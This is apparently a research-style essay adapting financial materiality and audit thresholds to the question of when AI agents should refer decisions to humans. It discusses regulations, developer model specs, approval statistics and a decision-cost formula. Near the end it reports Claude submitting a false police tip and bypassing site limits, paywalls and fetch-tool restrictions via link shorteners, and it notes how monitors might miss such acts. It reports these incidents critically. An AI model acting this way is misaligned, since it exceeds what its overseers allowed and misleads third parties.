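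A PCAOB staff report from October 2026 found continued improvement in audit deficiency rates across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). This makes favouritism toward four firms a less likely explanation, but a general loosening would produce the same result. Comparing the draft reports with the published ones would be the best way to find out. Firms may show any changes between the two to their clients' audit committees (CLS Blue Sky Blog), so a committee can ask to see them.

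Even an honest 5% failure rate would reveal little about materiality. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the audit industry's own guide to the results, explains that the findings concern compliance with standards and are not a full assessment of a firm. Inspectors mainly check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence, and an auditor who sets a higher materiality amount needs less of it. A firm could therefore reduce its failure rate somewhat by raising its materiality amounts, unless inspectors also challenged those amounts. Publishing each firm's average materiality amount next to its failure rate would show whether this was happening.

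### Language models as judges

Software that judged materiality the same way every time would remove one source of inconsistency, but as of late 2026 no published test appears to measure how accurately or consistently language models judge materiality.

The closest evidence comes from *The Stability Trap* (2026), a study of language models that check whether instructions have been followed. It measured how often each model agreed with itself when repeating the same checks over 90 runs. The yes-or-no verdicts were highly stable. The largest models were almost perfectly consistent, while small ones were occasionally inconsistent on instructions with several parts. But the reasons models gave for the same verdict varied a great deal from run to run.

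This would be a serious flaw in materiality judgments, because the audit committee has to check the reasons. If a model can give a different reason each time for leaving the pump maker's $900,000 of early sales alone, the committee can't tell which reason, if any, led to the verdict. It is unknown whether the same thing happens with materiality, since checking an instruction is a much more clear-cut task.

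Testing a model's accuracy on materiality would require an answer key, and the obvious ones are poor. The SEC's staff eventually accepted the company's view in all but three of the 108 exchanges that Acito and colleagues studied, so a model that answered "immaterial" every time would score 97%. The judgments of the investors in Christensen's experiments would be no better as a key. It would be easier to test whether a model responds to the right facts. Researchers could give it the pump maker's early sales twice, once with analysts forecasting $3.14 a share and once with a forecast of $3.10, which the company would have beaten without the error. A good model should rate the error as more serious in the first version, and its answer shouldn't change if the company makes valves instead of pumps.

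## Whose view of importance counts

No one can tell whether an auditor or a language model has judged materiality correctly without some idea of who the reasonable investor is. According to Rose (2017), in *The “Reasonable Investor” of Federal Securities Law*, no US statute, SEC rule or jury instruction identifies this investor. Anyone who applies the test therefore has to imagine the investor, and their conclusion can depend on whom they imagine.

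### An amateur, a professional or several people

Courts have suggested in scattered decisions that the reasonable investor understands basic finance, discounts sales talk and can do arithmetic with the figures in a report. But the Supreme Court said in a 1991 case that a misleading statement stays misleading if only a financial analyst would spot the facts that contradict it. Most scholars conclude that the courts have in mind a sensible amateur investor.

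Suppose the pump maker announces record sales, while page 140 of its annual report mentions that a customer who buys a third of its pumps may leave in March. A fund manager would find that warning, but most people with a few hundred shares would not. The announcement isn't misleading if the reasonable investor is the fund manager, because the total mix of information already includes the warning, but a court could well find it misleading if the reasonable investor is an amateur.

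Rose sets out the case for judging importance as a professional investor would. Few small investors read company reports. They pay the market price, which professionals set by trading on what the reports contain. People who sue under Rule 10b-5 usually rely on this, since *Basic* lets them claim that they trusted the price rather than the document. The argument is weaker for documents that companies write for small savers, such as a mutual fund's marketing.

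Other scholars doubt that either kind of investor is as rational as judges assume, because moods and irrelevant details affect real investment decisions. But a test that allowed for every bias would be hard to apply and might encourage people to be less sceptical of what companies tell them.

Lin (2015), in *Reasonable Investor(s)*, calls the single reasonable investor a "convenient fiction". This investor is a perfectly rational human of average wealth who holds shares for years and leaves the managers alone. Real investors include impulsive people, activists, experts and hedge funds. Lin wants regulators to recognise another type, the investor who trades by algorithm and can find information on page 140 as easily as on page 1. Joan Heminway, whom both Rose and Lin cite, found that women's investing habits were closer than men's to the courts' ideal, though not identical to it.

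Recognising several types of investor is easier for a broker, who can ask whether an investment suits a particular customer, than for a company, which publishes one report for everybody. If each type had a separate materiality test, the company would have to satisfy the most demanding one, and its reports would grow even longer. Sachs (2006), in *Materiality and Social Change*, makes a narrower proposal. Where market prices do not reliably reflect public information, courts would protect the "least sophisticated investor" but also require stronger proof that the defendant meant to deceive.

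### What judges demand of investors

The reasonable investor could be a description of how people invest or a standard they have to meet. Hoffman (2006), in *The "Duty" to Be a Rational Shareholder*, found that judges often treat it as a standard. Hoffman analysed 472 securities opinions from the Second Circuit and the trial courts below it. In about half of those that considered materiality, the court dismissed claims by presuming that a reasonable investor would have ignored the statement. Lawyers had generally thought such dismissals were rare. In effect, investors lost the protection of the law unless they investigated what they bought, weighed risks coldly and disregarded optimistic talk. Hoffman calls this an "ideological choice", since real people don't invest that way.

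The finding doesn't mean that half of all securities lawsuits fail on materiality. Defendants presumably raise the issue most often when their argument is good, and the opinions come from one region. But early rulings matter a great deal because almost no cases go to trial. Rose reports that only 21 of the nearly 5,000 securities class actions filed since 1995 had been tried. Instead, companies settle or a judge decides the case, usually without hearing expert evidence.

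Requiring investors to take care has some merit, because a law that protected people who ignore every warning would give them little reason to read warnings. But judges impose this requirement without admitting it, and they rely on what critics call hunches.

Rose compares investing with medicine. In an ordinary accident case, jurors can judge from experience how a reasonable driver behaves. They can't do this for surgery, so the law tells them to compare the defendant with a reasonable professional in the same field and to rely on expert witnesses. Jurors know little about investing too (in a 2013 survey, 53% of Americans had no money in the stock market), but nobody tells them what kind of investor to imagine. Rose therefore wants Congress or the SEC to define the reasonable investor, and wants judges to hear expert evidence on materiality before they let a class action proceed. The definition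 would take few resources to write, but Rose suggests that policymakers might find it uncomfortable. Defining the reasonable investor as a professional would mean telling millions of small savers that the test isn't about them.

### Financial returns or effects on other people

The reasonable investor's purpose is even more contentious. Atkins calls it "indisputable" that the common interest of reasonable investors is financial return. Peirce, in *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on Proposed Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, accepts that investors differ as individuals but says they share this interest as a class.

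The best argument for their view is that a good return on the shares is the only aim that would work as a common standard. The pump maker's shareholders might include a retired teacher, a church fund that worries about rivers and a hedge fund that cares only about the share price. All of them want the shares to do well, and the company can't count on them to agree about anything else. If the SEC required disclosure on other topics, it would also start to steer companies. Peirce points out that disclosure rules in other countries have changed which products companies make. On this view, a legislature that wants cleaner rivers should pass a law about rivers. The definition also predates Atkins. Hoffman cites a 2001 memo in which an SEC official described a long-standing view that reasonable investors generally focus on a company's profitability and financial outlook.

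Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, argued in 2021 that investors are the ones who decide what information they need, according to Mondaq's *SEC Commissioner Lee Dispels Myths About Materiality*. Public pension managers have told the SEC that climate disclosures contain valuable information they can't always get elsewhere (Chemnick, 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*). A pension fund that will be paying people in 2060 could want to know a company's climate risks for purely financial reasons, so part of this dispute is about time horizons and evidence rather than purpose.

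Atkins is wary of the investors who speak up most. One individual was the sole or lead sponsor of about 41% of the shareholder proposals that came to a vote in the past year, and only 8% of that person's proposals won a majority. In September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the rule that makes companies publish such proposals. No state requires boards to publish shareholder proposals, so managers would mostly decide whether to do so, according to Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*. The figures suggest that proposals are a poor sample of investor opinion, but abolishing the rule would remove one of the few ways for companies to learn what actual shareholders think is important.

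Under the European Union's double materiality rule, a company must report on a topic if it affects the company's finances or if the company's activities significantly affect people or the environment. Under the European standards, the significance of these effects on people or the environment depends on how grave, widespread and hard to put right they are, and also on how likely they are if they have not happened yet.

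Suppose solvent from the pump maker's factory leaks into the wells of a nearby village, and cleaning them would cost $300,000. That is less than a tenth of overall materiality, and an investor interested only in returns might never need to know about it. Under double materiality, the leak belongs in the report even if it costs the company nothing. The best argument for this is that the villagers, unlike investors, can't protect themselves by selling shares, and the company will probably know about the leak before they do. But double materiality has no single reader whose aims could settle a borderline case, so someone, usually the company, has to decide how many contaminated wells are enough to report.

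Both regimes have shrunk. The SEC adopted climate disclosure rules in 2024, suspended them that April because of lawsuits, and in March 2025 voted to stop defending them, according to Green Building Law Update's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). The SEC now proposes to withdraw them entirely, mainly arguing that they exceed its legal authority. Comments closed on 3 August 2026, and the SEC has apparently not made a final decision. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to limit sustainability reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, but kept double materiality for those companies.

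Auditors who check sustainability reports have to decide what is material without a profit figure to take 5% of. According to ISCA, Singapore's accountancy body, the IAASB published guidance with examples for these auditors in June 2026.

### What changes when an AI applies the test

The reasonable investor test works as well as it does partly because investors share one main aim, the company knows whom its reports are for, and the share price later gives some evidence of what mattered. These conditions hold to different degrees when an AI agent has to decide whether to refer something:

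| The AI acts for | One main aim? | Known recipients? | A check afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors (for comparison) | Mostly | Yes | Share prices, imperfectly |
| One user | No, but the user can explain | Yes | The user's reaction, if the user finds out |
| A firm whose customers are affected | For the firm, but not for its customers | Managers, yes. Customers hear nothing | Complaints, lost sales and lawsuits |
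| A public with conflicting values | No | Nobody clearly speaks for everyone | Appeals, courts and elections, slowly |

An agent that serves one user has little need to consider what an average person would care about. The older law of misrepresentation has a better rule. According to Rose, a fact counted as material if a reasonable person would care about it, or if the speaker knew or had reason to know that this particular listener would. A travel-booking agent that knows its user has a bad knee should therefore ask before booking a hotel without a lift, even though most travellers wouldn't mind. The user can also tell the agent afterwards that it should have asked, which is a more direct check than a share price but only covers the choices the user notices.

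The agent could also repeat the mistake that Hoffman found in the courts. If it imagines a perfectly attentive user, it can put a warning on line 300 of an activity log and treat the user as informed. It has to imagine a user about as busy as the real one.

Deciding whose view counts is harder when the agent works for a firm. Suppose the pump maker has an agent that schedules warranty repairs, and the agent learns to leave remote customers until last. This saves $200,000 a year, or 0.25% of profit. A sensible finance chief would not want to be asked about such a small sum, but the delays will leave some farms without water for three weeks. Customers might eventually switch brands, although most will never learn why the engineer came late.

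This resembles the dispute over double materiality, but Peirce's argument doesn't carry over well. Peirce argues mainly that Congress gave the SEC a limited job and left other problems to other bodies. No comparable limit stops the pump maker from telling its agent to consider the farms. The agent also causes the delay itself, whereas the SEC only decides what investors get to read about such things.

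When an agent allocates something on behalf of the public, such as school places, the people affected have no shared aim. Some parents think siblings should stay together, and others think every child should have an equal chance at the best school. An average of their views would not represent any actual person. Disagreement among reasonable people about the right answer is itself a good reason for the agent not to decide alone.

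### Three substitutes for the reasonable investor

The simplest substitute is a reasonable principal, so the agent refers whatever a sensible person in its user's or owner's position would want to be asked about. This standard is close to the agency-law duty to disclose that Kolt discusses, and it suits an agent with one user. Its weakness is that the principal may not suffer the harm, as with the farms, or may prefer not to know.

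Alternatively, the agent could refer a decision if a reasonable person affected by it would object that nobody had been asked. This would catch the late repairs. But nearly every decision disappoints somebody, so to avoid referring nearly everything, the agent would have to count only objections that people would make without knowing whether they stood to gain or lose. The agent also has to know who the affected people are, which can be difficult when they are strangers to its user.

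The remaining option is for a body with the authority to do so, such as a legislature or a board, to list the decisions that must go to a person. The agent then follows the list instead of judging what a hypothetical person would consider important. Rose objects that the reasonable investor standard leaves judges and juries making policy, though they answer to nobody for it. A list avoids this, and an outsider can easily check whether the agent followed it. But it has the same kind of gaps as the SEC's list of reportable events, and its drafters can leave off anything inconvenient.

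### A hospital waiting list

In a hypothetical hospital, 540 people are waiting for routine hip replacements. Surgeons decide which patients are urgent, and the rest are treated in the order they joined the list. The hospital has 20 routine slots a week, but two go unused because patients cancel late, so the wait is 30 weeks. The operations manager asks an AI scheduling system to reduce the number of unused slots.

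The system learns to predict who will cancel, and starts booking those patients later, for days when it has a substitute ready. Every slot is now filled and the average wait falls to 27 weeks. But of every 540 patients, 440 wait 25 weeks and 100 wait 36. Many of the 100 live far away, have no car or look after a sick relative. Nobody told the system to consider any of that, and no patient's medical priority has changed. Should the system have asked somebody before making this change?

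If the reasonable principal is the operations manager, the change in order is probably not important enough to report. The manager asked for fewer unused slots and got them, and would not want a message each time the order changed. A member of the hospital's board would want to know, because the board has to answer for whether the hospital treats patients fairly. So the result depends on which principal the system imagines, the same problem that page 140 posed for the courts.

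The board's list might not help either. Suppose it requires a person to approve any change in a patient's urgency, any removal from the waiting list and any wait likely to exceed a year. None of these has happened. The board wrote the list for human schedulers and did not expect a scheduler to rank patients by how likely they were to cancel.

The imagined patient's view gives the clearest reason to refer the change. A patient who did not know which group they would be in would have about an 81% chance of gaining five weeks and a 19% chance of losing six, an average gain of nearly three weeks. Many reasonable patients would therefore accept the new order, but some would think it wrong to make people wait longer because they have no car. Even a patient who favoured the change could object that scheduling software had decided it without asking anyone.

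The same patient would not object if the system moved someone forward because a surgeon had found that that person's hip was getting worse, since patients expect medical need to affect the order. The system has to refer the new reason for ranking people, but only once, however many patients it moves.

Asking all 540 patients would be impractical, and a poll would let the 440 outvote the 100. The operations manager is also a poor choice, because the manager's own target depends on the answer. The hospital should send the question to a committee that includes doctors and patients' representatives and is not accountable for unused slots. This differs from securities law, where the investors whose concerns determine what is material also receive the information. Here the patients' concerns determine whether to refer the change, but the committee decides it.

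If the committee takes a month to meet, the hospital loses about nine operations. The system could recover some of them by offering each cancelled slot to the first person on the waiting list who can come at short notice, which pushes nobody back. Once the committee has decided, the board can add "any new reason for ranking patients" to its list of questions to refer, so that the next scheduling system can refer such a question without first working out what a patient would consider important.

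## Thresholds now used to send AI decisions to people

Regulators and AI developers already have rules for when people review what an AI system does. Regulators mostly set thresholds for which systems people must examine, while developers set thresholds for when a model should stop in the middle of a task. The developers' thresholds are closer to the choice the hospital's scheduling system faced.

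### How US banks grade their models

US regulators have published guidance since 2011 on checking the statistical models banks use for lending and trading. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced that guidance with what CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) calls a "materiality-based approach to model governance".

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually called SR 26-2, bases a model's materiality on its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the bank's decisions rely on the model, which the bank can often measure, for example by the size of the loan portfolio involved. Purpose is qualitative, and a model that helps the bank meet regulations or manage its financial risks is generally more material than one that doesn't.

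Suppose a bank has one model that prices $4 billion of mortgages, another that calculates how much cash regulators require the bank to hold, and a third that predicts queues at its branches. The mortgage model is material because of its exposure, and the cash model because of its purpose. The queue model probably isn't material, so the bank may only need to keep it on a list and watch for changes that would make it material, such as a manager starting to use the forecasts to decide which branches to close.

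This is similar to how an auditor combines a percentage with qualitative factors, but the regulators give no percentage, so each bank sets its own thresholds. The regulators also expect banks to keep track of immaterial models, whereas auditors need not track clearly trivial errors. Banks should also consider their models together, because twenty small models that rely on the same forecast of house prices could all go wrong at once.

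A bank should test a model more thoroughly and monitor it more closely the more material the model is. The people who challenge the model need expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. If the bank urgently needs a model before they have finished reviewing it, the bank should warn the people relying on the model about its limits and consider restricting its use.

All of this determines how closely people check a model, but not which of its decisions go to a person. If the mortgage model wrongly prices one family's loan, nothing in the guidance requires a loan officer to review that loan. People are more likely to notice if the model's errors persistently exceed the bank's limits, and they would then consider adjusting or rebuilding the model.

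A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to work out their own controls. So if an agent reads an applicant's score from a credit model and writes the letter refusing the loan, the guidance covers the score but not the agent. The regulators plan to ask the public for information about such systems, according to KPMG (2026), and in July CRA still described the request as planned.

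A bank could establish an agent's exposure and purpose about as easily as a credit model's. The reasonable case for leaving agents out is that they are harder to test. Banks check a credit model by comparing its predictions with what borrowers later did, which is much harder to do for an agent that does a different job every day.

The guidance is optional even for the models it covers. The regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

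### Material influence in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, also uses the idea of materiality. One of its annexes lists sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring and grading exams. Systems built for these uses normally count as high-risk, and their developers must, among other duties, design them so that people can oversee them.

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including by "not materially influencing" the outcome of a decision. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

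- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It only prepares for an assessment.

A bright-line rule overrides all four. A system is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things like their work performance or reliability.

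Suppose the pump maker advertises a job and gets 300 applications. Software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 20 and picks one. The recruiter chose the winner, but the software in effect rejected 280 people. The software's role would be covered by a test of material influence, but not by a rule based only on who made the final decision. The ranking would usually count as profiling too. Software that only converted the applications to a common format would probably be exempt.

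Under the Act's preamble, a system lacks material influence if it has no impact on the substance of the decision, and thereby on its outcome. This seems close to the Supreme Court's approach in *TSC*, where a missing fact could be material without changing the vote. The European test applies the idea to the software's contribution to a decision, and the list determines the importance of the decision itself.

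Developers decide for themselves whether their systems are exempt, and they have an obvious interest in deciding that they are. The Act makes them write down their assessment before they sell the system and show it to the authorities on request, so the assessment only helps if somebody asks to see it. Flagstar's executives had no such duty to record how they judged the attack on their bank.

The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment taking effect that month postponed them to 2 December 2027, so nobody yet knows how many developers will claim the exemption.

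### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, sets mainly numerical thresholds. It treats a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage such risks. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

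The figures set how much harm is enough, but a developer still has to judge probability and cause, because the risk must also be "foreseeable and material" and the model must "materially contribute" to the harm. As with Form 8-K, somebody also has to decide that an event falls into a reportable category before the deadline has much effect.

These thresholds are far too high for deciding what an agent should refer to people day to day. An agent that caused $600 million of damage in March and another $600 million in June would stay under the property-damage threshold both times, because the law counts each incident separately. The legislature was concerned with disasters, and a fixed number suits that purpose because a developer can't argue about whether 60 deaths are important.

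### What developers tell their models

Developers' own documents deal with individual decisions, and they leave the model to apply the criteria.

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells a model to consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that an agent should fill in missing details by itself "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

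Suppose a manager at the pump maker tells an agent to delete the old supplier contracts. "Old" could mean expired or more than five years old. The agent has no reason to ask which if both readings pick out the same 40 files, but it should ask if they differ by a dozen contracts that are still in force. So the agent should ask when its guess changes what it does, and the side effects determine how much a wrong guess matters. For longer tasks, the Model Spec also describes agreeing on a scope in advance, including when the agent must pause for approval, so that a list replaces part of the agent's judgment.

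Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, puts more emphasis on the time a long task can lose while waiting for a person. Claude should therefore look for ways to keep working, such as posing a question and carrying on with something else, or making choices that are easy to reverse. It should take special care before destructive actions, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. This is similar to the calculation in *Act or Escalate?*, but without numbers. The constitution also says that reporting that it can't do a task as specified is much better than bypassing a safeguard.

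Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft runs to 37 pages and should guide model development from 2027. It bans certain actions outright, and Microsoft was asking for comments on it, according to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026). The provision most relevant to escalation requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, as THE Journal reported that month. This is nearly a bright-line rule, though the model still has to recognise when a clever solution is a workaround.

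Each of these thresholds mixes fixed triggers with judgment in one of the ways that disclosure rules do:

| Threshold | Fixed part | Judgment | Who judges | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | None, unless the bank adds one | How much the bank relies on the model, and for what | Bank | People check the model more closely |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | List of uses, with profiling always counted | Whether the system materially influences decisions | Developer | Oversight and other duties apply |
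| SB 53 | 50 people or $1 billion | Whether the risk is foreseeable and material | Developer | Published safety plans and incident reports |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Any scope agreed in advance | Whether a guess about the user's intent changes the action | Model | Model asks the user |
| Anthropic's constitution | A few absolute prohibitions | Whether a pause is worth the delay | Model | Model asks, or makes a reversible choice |
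| Microsoft's draft code | Banned actions | Whether a step would get round a rule | Model | Model fails the task |

The developers' criteria mostly send questions to the user, which achieves nothing if the user has told the agent to hide a payment from the auditor.

### How often agents ask and people refuse

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Perhaps nearly all the requests were fine and the agent was asking too often, or perhaps users were approving requests without reading them and should have refused some. The approval rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations. To find out, someone would have to check a sample of approved requests or insert a few that every careful user would refuse.

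Anthropic responded by offering a mode in which a second model reviews risky actions in the user's place. If it blocks an action, Claude must look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops Claude and brings in the user. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewing model wrongly blocked about 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which Claude exceeded what the user wanted. A user who read every request carefully would probably miss fewer, but users approve 93% of requests, which is a reason to doubt that many read them carefully.

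An earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, found that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which works only if they are looking when something goes wrong.

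Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification on the most complex tasks, more than twice as often as users interrupted it. This shows that the model responded to difficulty, but not whether it asked about the right things. In the same study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions in a day and referred only the irreversible ones would send about four requests. The true rate could be higher, because a model classified the actions from limited context and may have missed some irreversible ones.

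These numbers cover models from early 2026 and one company's customers, and about half of those customers' agent activity was software engineering. Coding is an easy setting for escalation because programmers can usually undo a change and understand what the agent is asking. Approval rates for an agent that handles insurance claims could be quite different.

It is harder to measure whether models judge well when to ask, because somebody has to establish which actions the user would have wanted to hear about. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju avoided this problem by using decisions with recorded human choices. OpenAI took another approach in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which presents tests of how well models follow the Model Spec. These tests can show whether a model follows OpenAI's criteria, but if the criteria were wrong, a model could follow them perfectly and still ask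 too little.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved*, 2026). On a police site about unsolved murders in Philadelphia, it submitted a form indicating that it might have information about one of them (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, 2026). The police marked the tip as spam. Anthropic notified them on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent the tip (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), and the police called the delay unacceptable.

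Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts such cases into four groups. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and the cases as much less severe than security incidents it had reported in July and September.

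The regulators' thresholds would not have applied to the false tip. SR 26-2 is for banks and excludes agents. The EU Act's list includes some police uses of AI, such as judging the reliability of evidence. It might therefore cover software that sorted tips for a European police force, but not an outside agent that sent one. Nobody was hurt, so the SB 53 figures were irrelevant.

A spending limit would also have missed it, because the form was free. A confidence threshold probably would have too, since filling in a form is easy. A rule like Microsoft's against working around restrictions would not obviously have applied, because Claude faced no restriction. Anthropic's warning about destructive actions fits poorly, because Claude did not delete or damage anything. OpenAI's concern with real-world side effects fits better, but only if the model recognised that an example task on a live site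 has real effects. Irreversibility, one of the three conditions in the sample rule from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, would have been the surest trigger, because nobody can unsend a tip.

In most of the other three groups, by contrast, Claude met an obstacle, and the right response was to stop and report it. Microsoft's draft rule and Anthropic's constitution both cover this, so Anthropic had already written down a suitable criterion by January. The false tip doesn't test that criterion, because Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 before it published the constitution. But the other cases suggest that writing a good criterion is easier than getting a model to apply it when it is close to finishing a task.

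Software could have caught some of the workarounds without relying on Claude's judgment. A request to a link-shortening service is suspicious when it comes right after a fetching tool has refused an address. A simple count of refusals, like the one in Claude Code, would do worse here, because a model that gets round the obstacle on its second attempt has had only one refusal and never reaches the limit of three in a row.

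The false murder tip would have been easiest to catch in the software between Claude and the web. Such software can usually distinguish reading a page from submitting a form, so it could have held every submission for a person to review without judging whether the tip was serious. But a test that carries out tasks on random pages would produce many harmless submissions, and a tired reviewer might have approved the tip along with the rest. Anthropic adopted a much cruder rule after the event. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, which removes the danger but also rules out any test that needs the real web.

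Catching the tip after submission would have been harder. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an action, ends the task and alerts a person when a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The tip would probably not have triggered it, because this test included web access. A monitor looking for misbehaviour might not flag a neatly completed form. Even if it did, people at Anthropic read only about 1 in 2,000 flagged transcripts, so a person would be unlikely to read this one unless the monitors ranked serious cases first.

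Size would have been a poor guide to that ranking. The spam form's consequences were as trivial as those of the supermarket's crate of oranges, but it was a false statement to the police about a killing, and the police told reporters that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families". These qualitative factors are much like the ones that make a small accounting error material, and a manager at Anthropic would surely have wanted to hear about the tip the same day.

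A reporting deadline would have shortened only the last part of the delay, because neither the auditors' one-day rule nor the SB 53 deadline would start to run until somebody at Anthropic noticed what Claude had sent.

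## Building an AI escalation test from the parts of materiality

Irreversibility is the condition that best fits the false tip to the police, but it would have missed the supplier who shared a bank account with an employee. A spending limit would have missed both. Securities law and auditing use several rules together, so that one can catch what another misses, and a company could do the same with an AI. No published work proposes the procedure below as a whole, and nobody has tested it, but its central calculation dates from 1970 and other authors have suggested some of its parts separately.

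Suppose an insurer's AI settles 40,000 small claims a month for things like broken windows, lost luggage and dented cars. It can pay a claim, reduce it, refuse it or send it to a person.

| Part | Counterpart for companies | Setting for the claims AI |
|---|---|---|
| List always referred | Fraud by managers, whatever the amount | Refusals for suspected fraud, injuries, payments above $5,000, any new reason for refusing claims |
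| Qualitative overrides | The nine conditions in Bulletin 99 | The customer would be left without heating or a car, or the same reading of the policy would decide many other claims |
| Trivial floor | Clearly trivial amount | The error could not exceed $20 |
| Numerical first assumption | 5% of pre-tax profit | More than a 5% chance of a serious error |
| Running total | The auditor's list of uncorrected errors | $50,000 of small errors a month |
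| Named recipient and deadline | The auditor's report to the board, and the one-day rule | The fraud team, within one working day |
| Written reason for not referring | The explanation to the audit committee of why errors are immaterial | A dated note when the AI settles a borderline claim alone |

The AI has to check the list and the overrides before it applies the floor, or it would discard a $15 fraud for being small. Once it recognises an item on the list, it must refer the claim. An override makes referral the default, and the AI may settle the claim only if it records why the circumstance doesn't matter this time. This is stricter than Bulletin 99, whose conditions only "may well" make an error material, because accountants can discuss a doubtful case with colleagues, while the AI usually settles a claim within seconds.

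### Where the 5% comes from

The threshold is the one DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derived, restated in terms of the chance of error. Suppose a review costs *c* and always catches an error, while an uncaught error costs *L* (here the loss from a mistake, not the labour of a review). The AI should refer a claim when its chance of being wrong, *p*, exceeds *c*/*L*, because settling the claim alone then costs more on average than the review. If *c* is $20 and *L* is $400, it refers any claim with more than a 5% chance of error.

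C. K. Chow worked out the idea for pattern-recognition machines in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). A machine that reads handwritten letters, for example, does better if it can set aside the ones it is unsure of. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for yes-or-no questions. If setting a case aside is a fifth as bad as an error, the machine answers "yes" when the chance of yes is above 80%, answers "no" when it is below 20%, and sets aside everything in between. The insurer's fraction is 20/400, so the AI would have to be more than 95% sure of an answer before giving it.

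The 2020 paper adds that the machine only has to determine which side of the line a case is on, which makes the rule easier to use. It doesn't matter whether the chance of yes is 88% or 96%. Likewise, the claims AI doesn't have to distinguish a 1% chance of error from a 3% chance.

Suppose that 36,000 of the month's claims each have a 0.1% chance of a serious error, 3,000 have a 2% chance and 1,000 have a 15% chance. The insurer could draw the line in four places:

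| Claims referred | Cost of reviews | Cost of uncaught errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $98,400 | $98,400 |
| The 1,000 riskiest | $20,000 | $38,400 | $58,400 |
| The 4,000 riskiest | $80,000 | $14,400 | $94,400 |
| All 40,000 | $800,000 | $0 | $800,000 |

Applying the 5% rule means choosing the second row, which lets about 96 serious errors through each month because finding them would cost more than the errors themselves.

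The $400 is an average, so the threshold for referral should vary with the cost of an error on each claim. If an error on a particular claim would cost $4,000, the AI should refer it when the chance of error is above 0.5%. Courts declined to multiply probability by magnitude in this way in *Basic*, but an insurer can do so for ordinary claims because it can estimate both numbers from thousands of past mistakes. The formula also sets the trivial floor. If an error could not exceed $15, a $20 review would lose money even if the AI was certainly wrong.

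Chow's machine set difficult cases aside, and later research on "learning to defer" also considered the person who receives them. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) traces this work to papers from 2018 and 2020 in which a system was trained simultaneously to make predictions and to decide when to hand over. Such a system can learn to refer the cases that people handle better than it does, which are not always its hardest cases. If the insurer's reviewers can't judge water damage from photographs either, referring those claims gains nothing.

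The AI can also gather more information before it decides whether to refer. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies AI agents that pass work to a stronger model, and treats each step of a task as a choice between handing over and continuing in order to learn more. Suppose the claims AI has an 8% chance of being wrong about a broken window, so it should refer the claim, which costs $20. Asking the customer for a photograph would cost $2. Four times out of five, the photograph lowers the chance of error to 1%. Otherwise, the chance of error rises to 36% and the AI refers the claim. Asking first costs $9.20 on average, less than half the cost of referring at once.

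### Ten thousand errors of ten dollars

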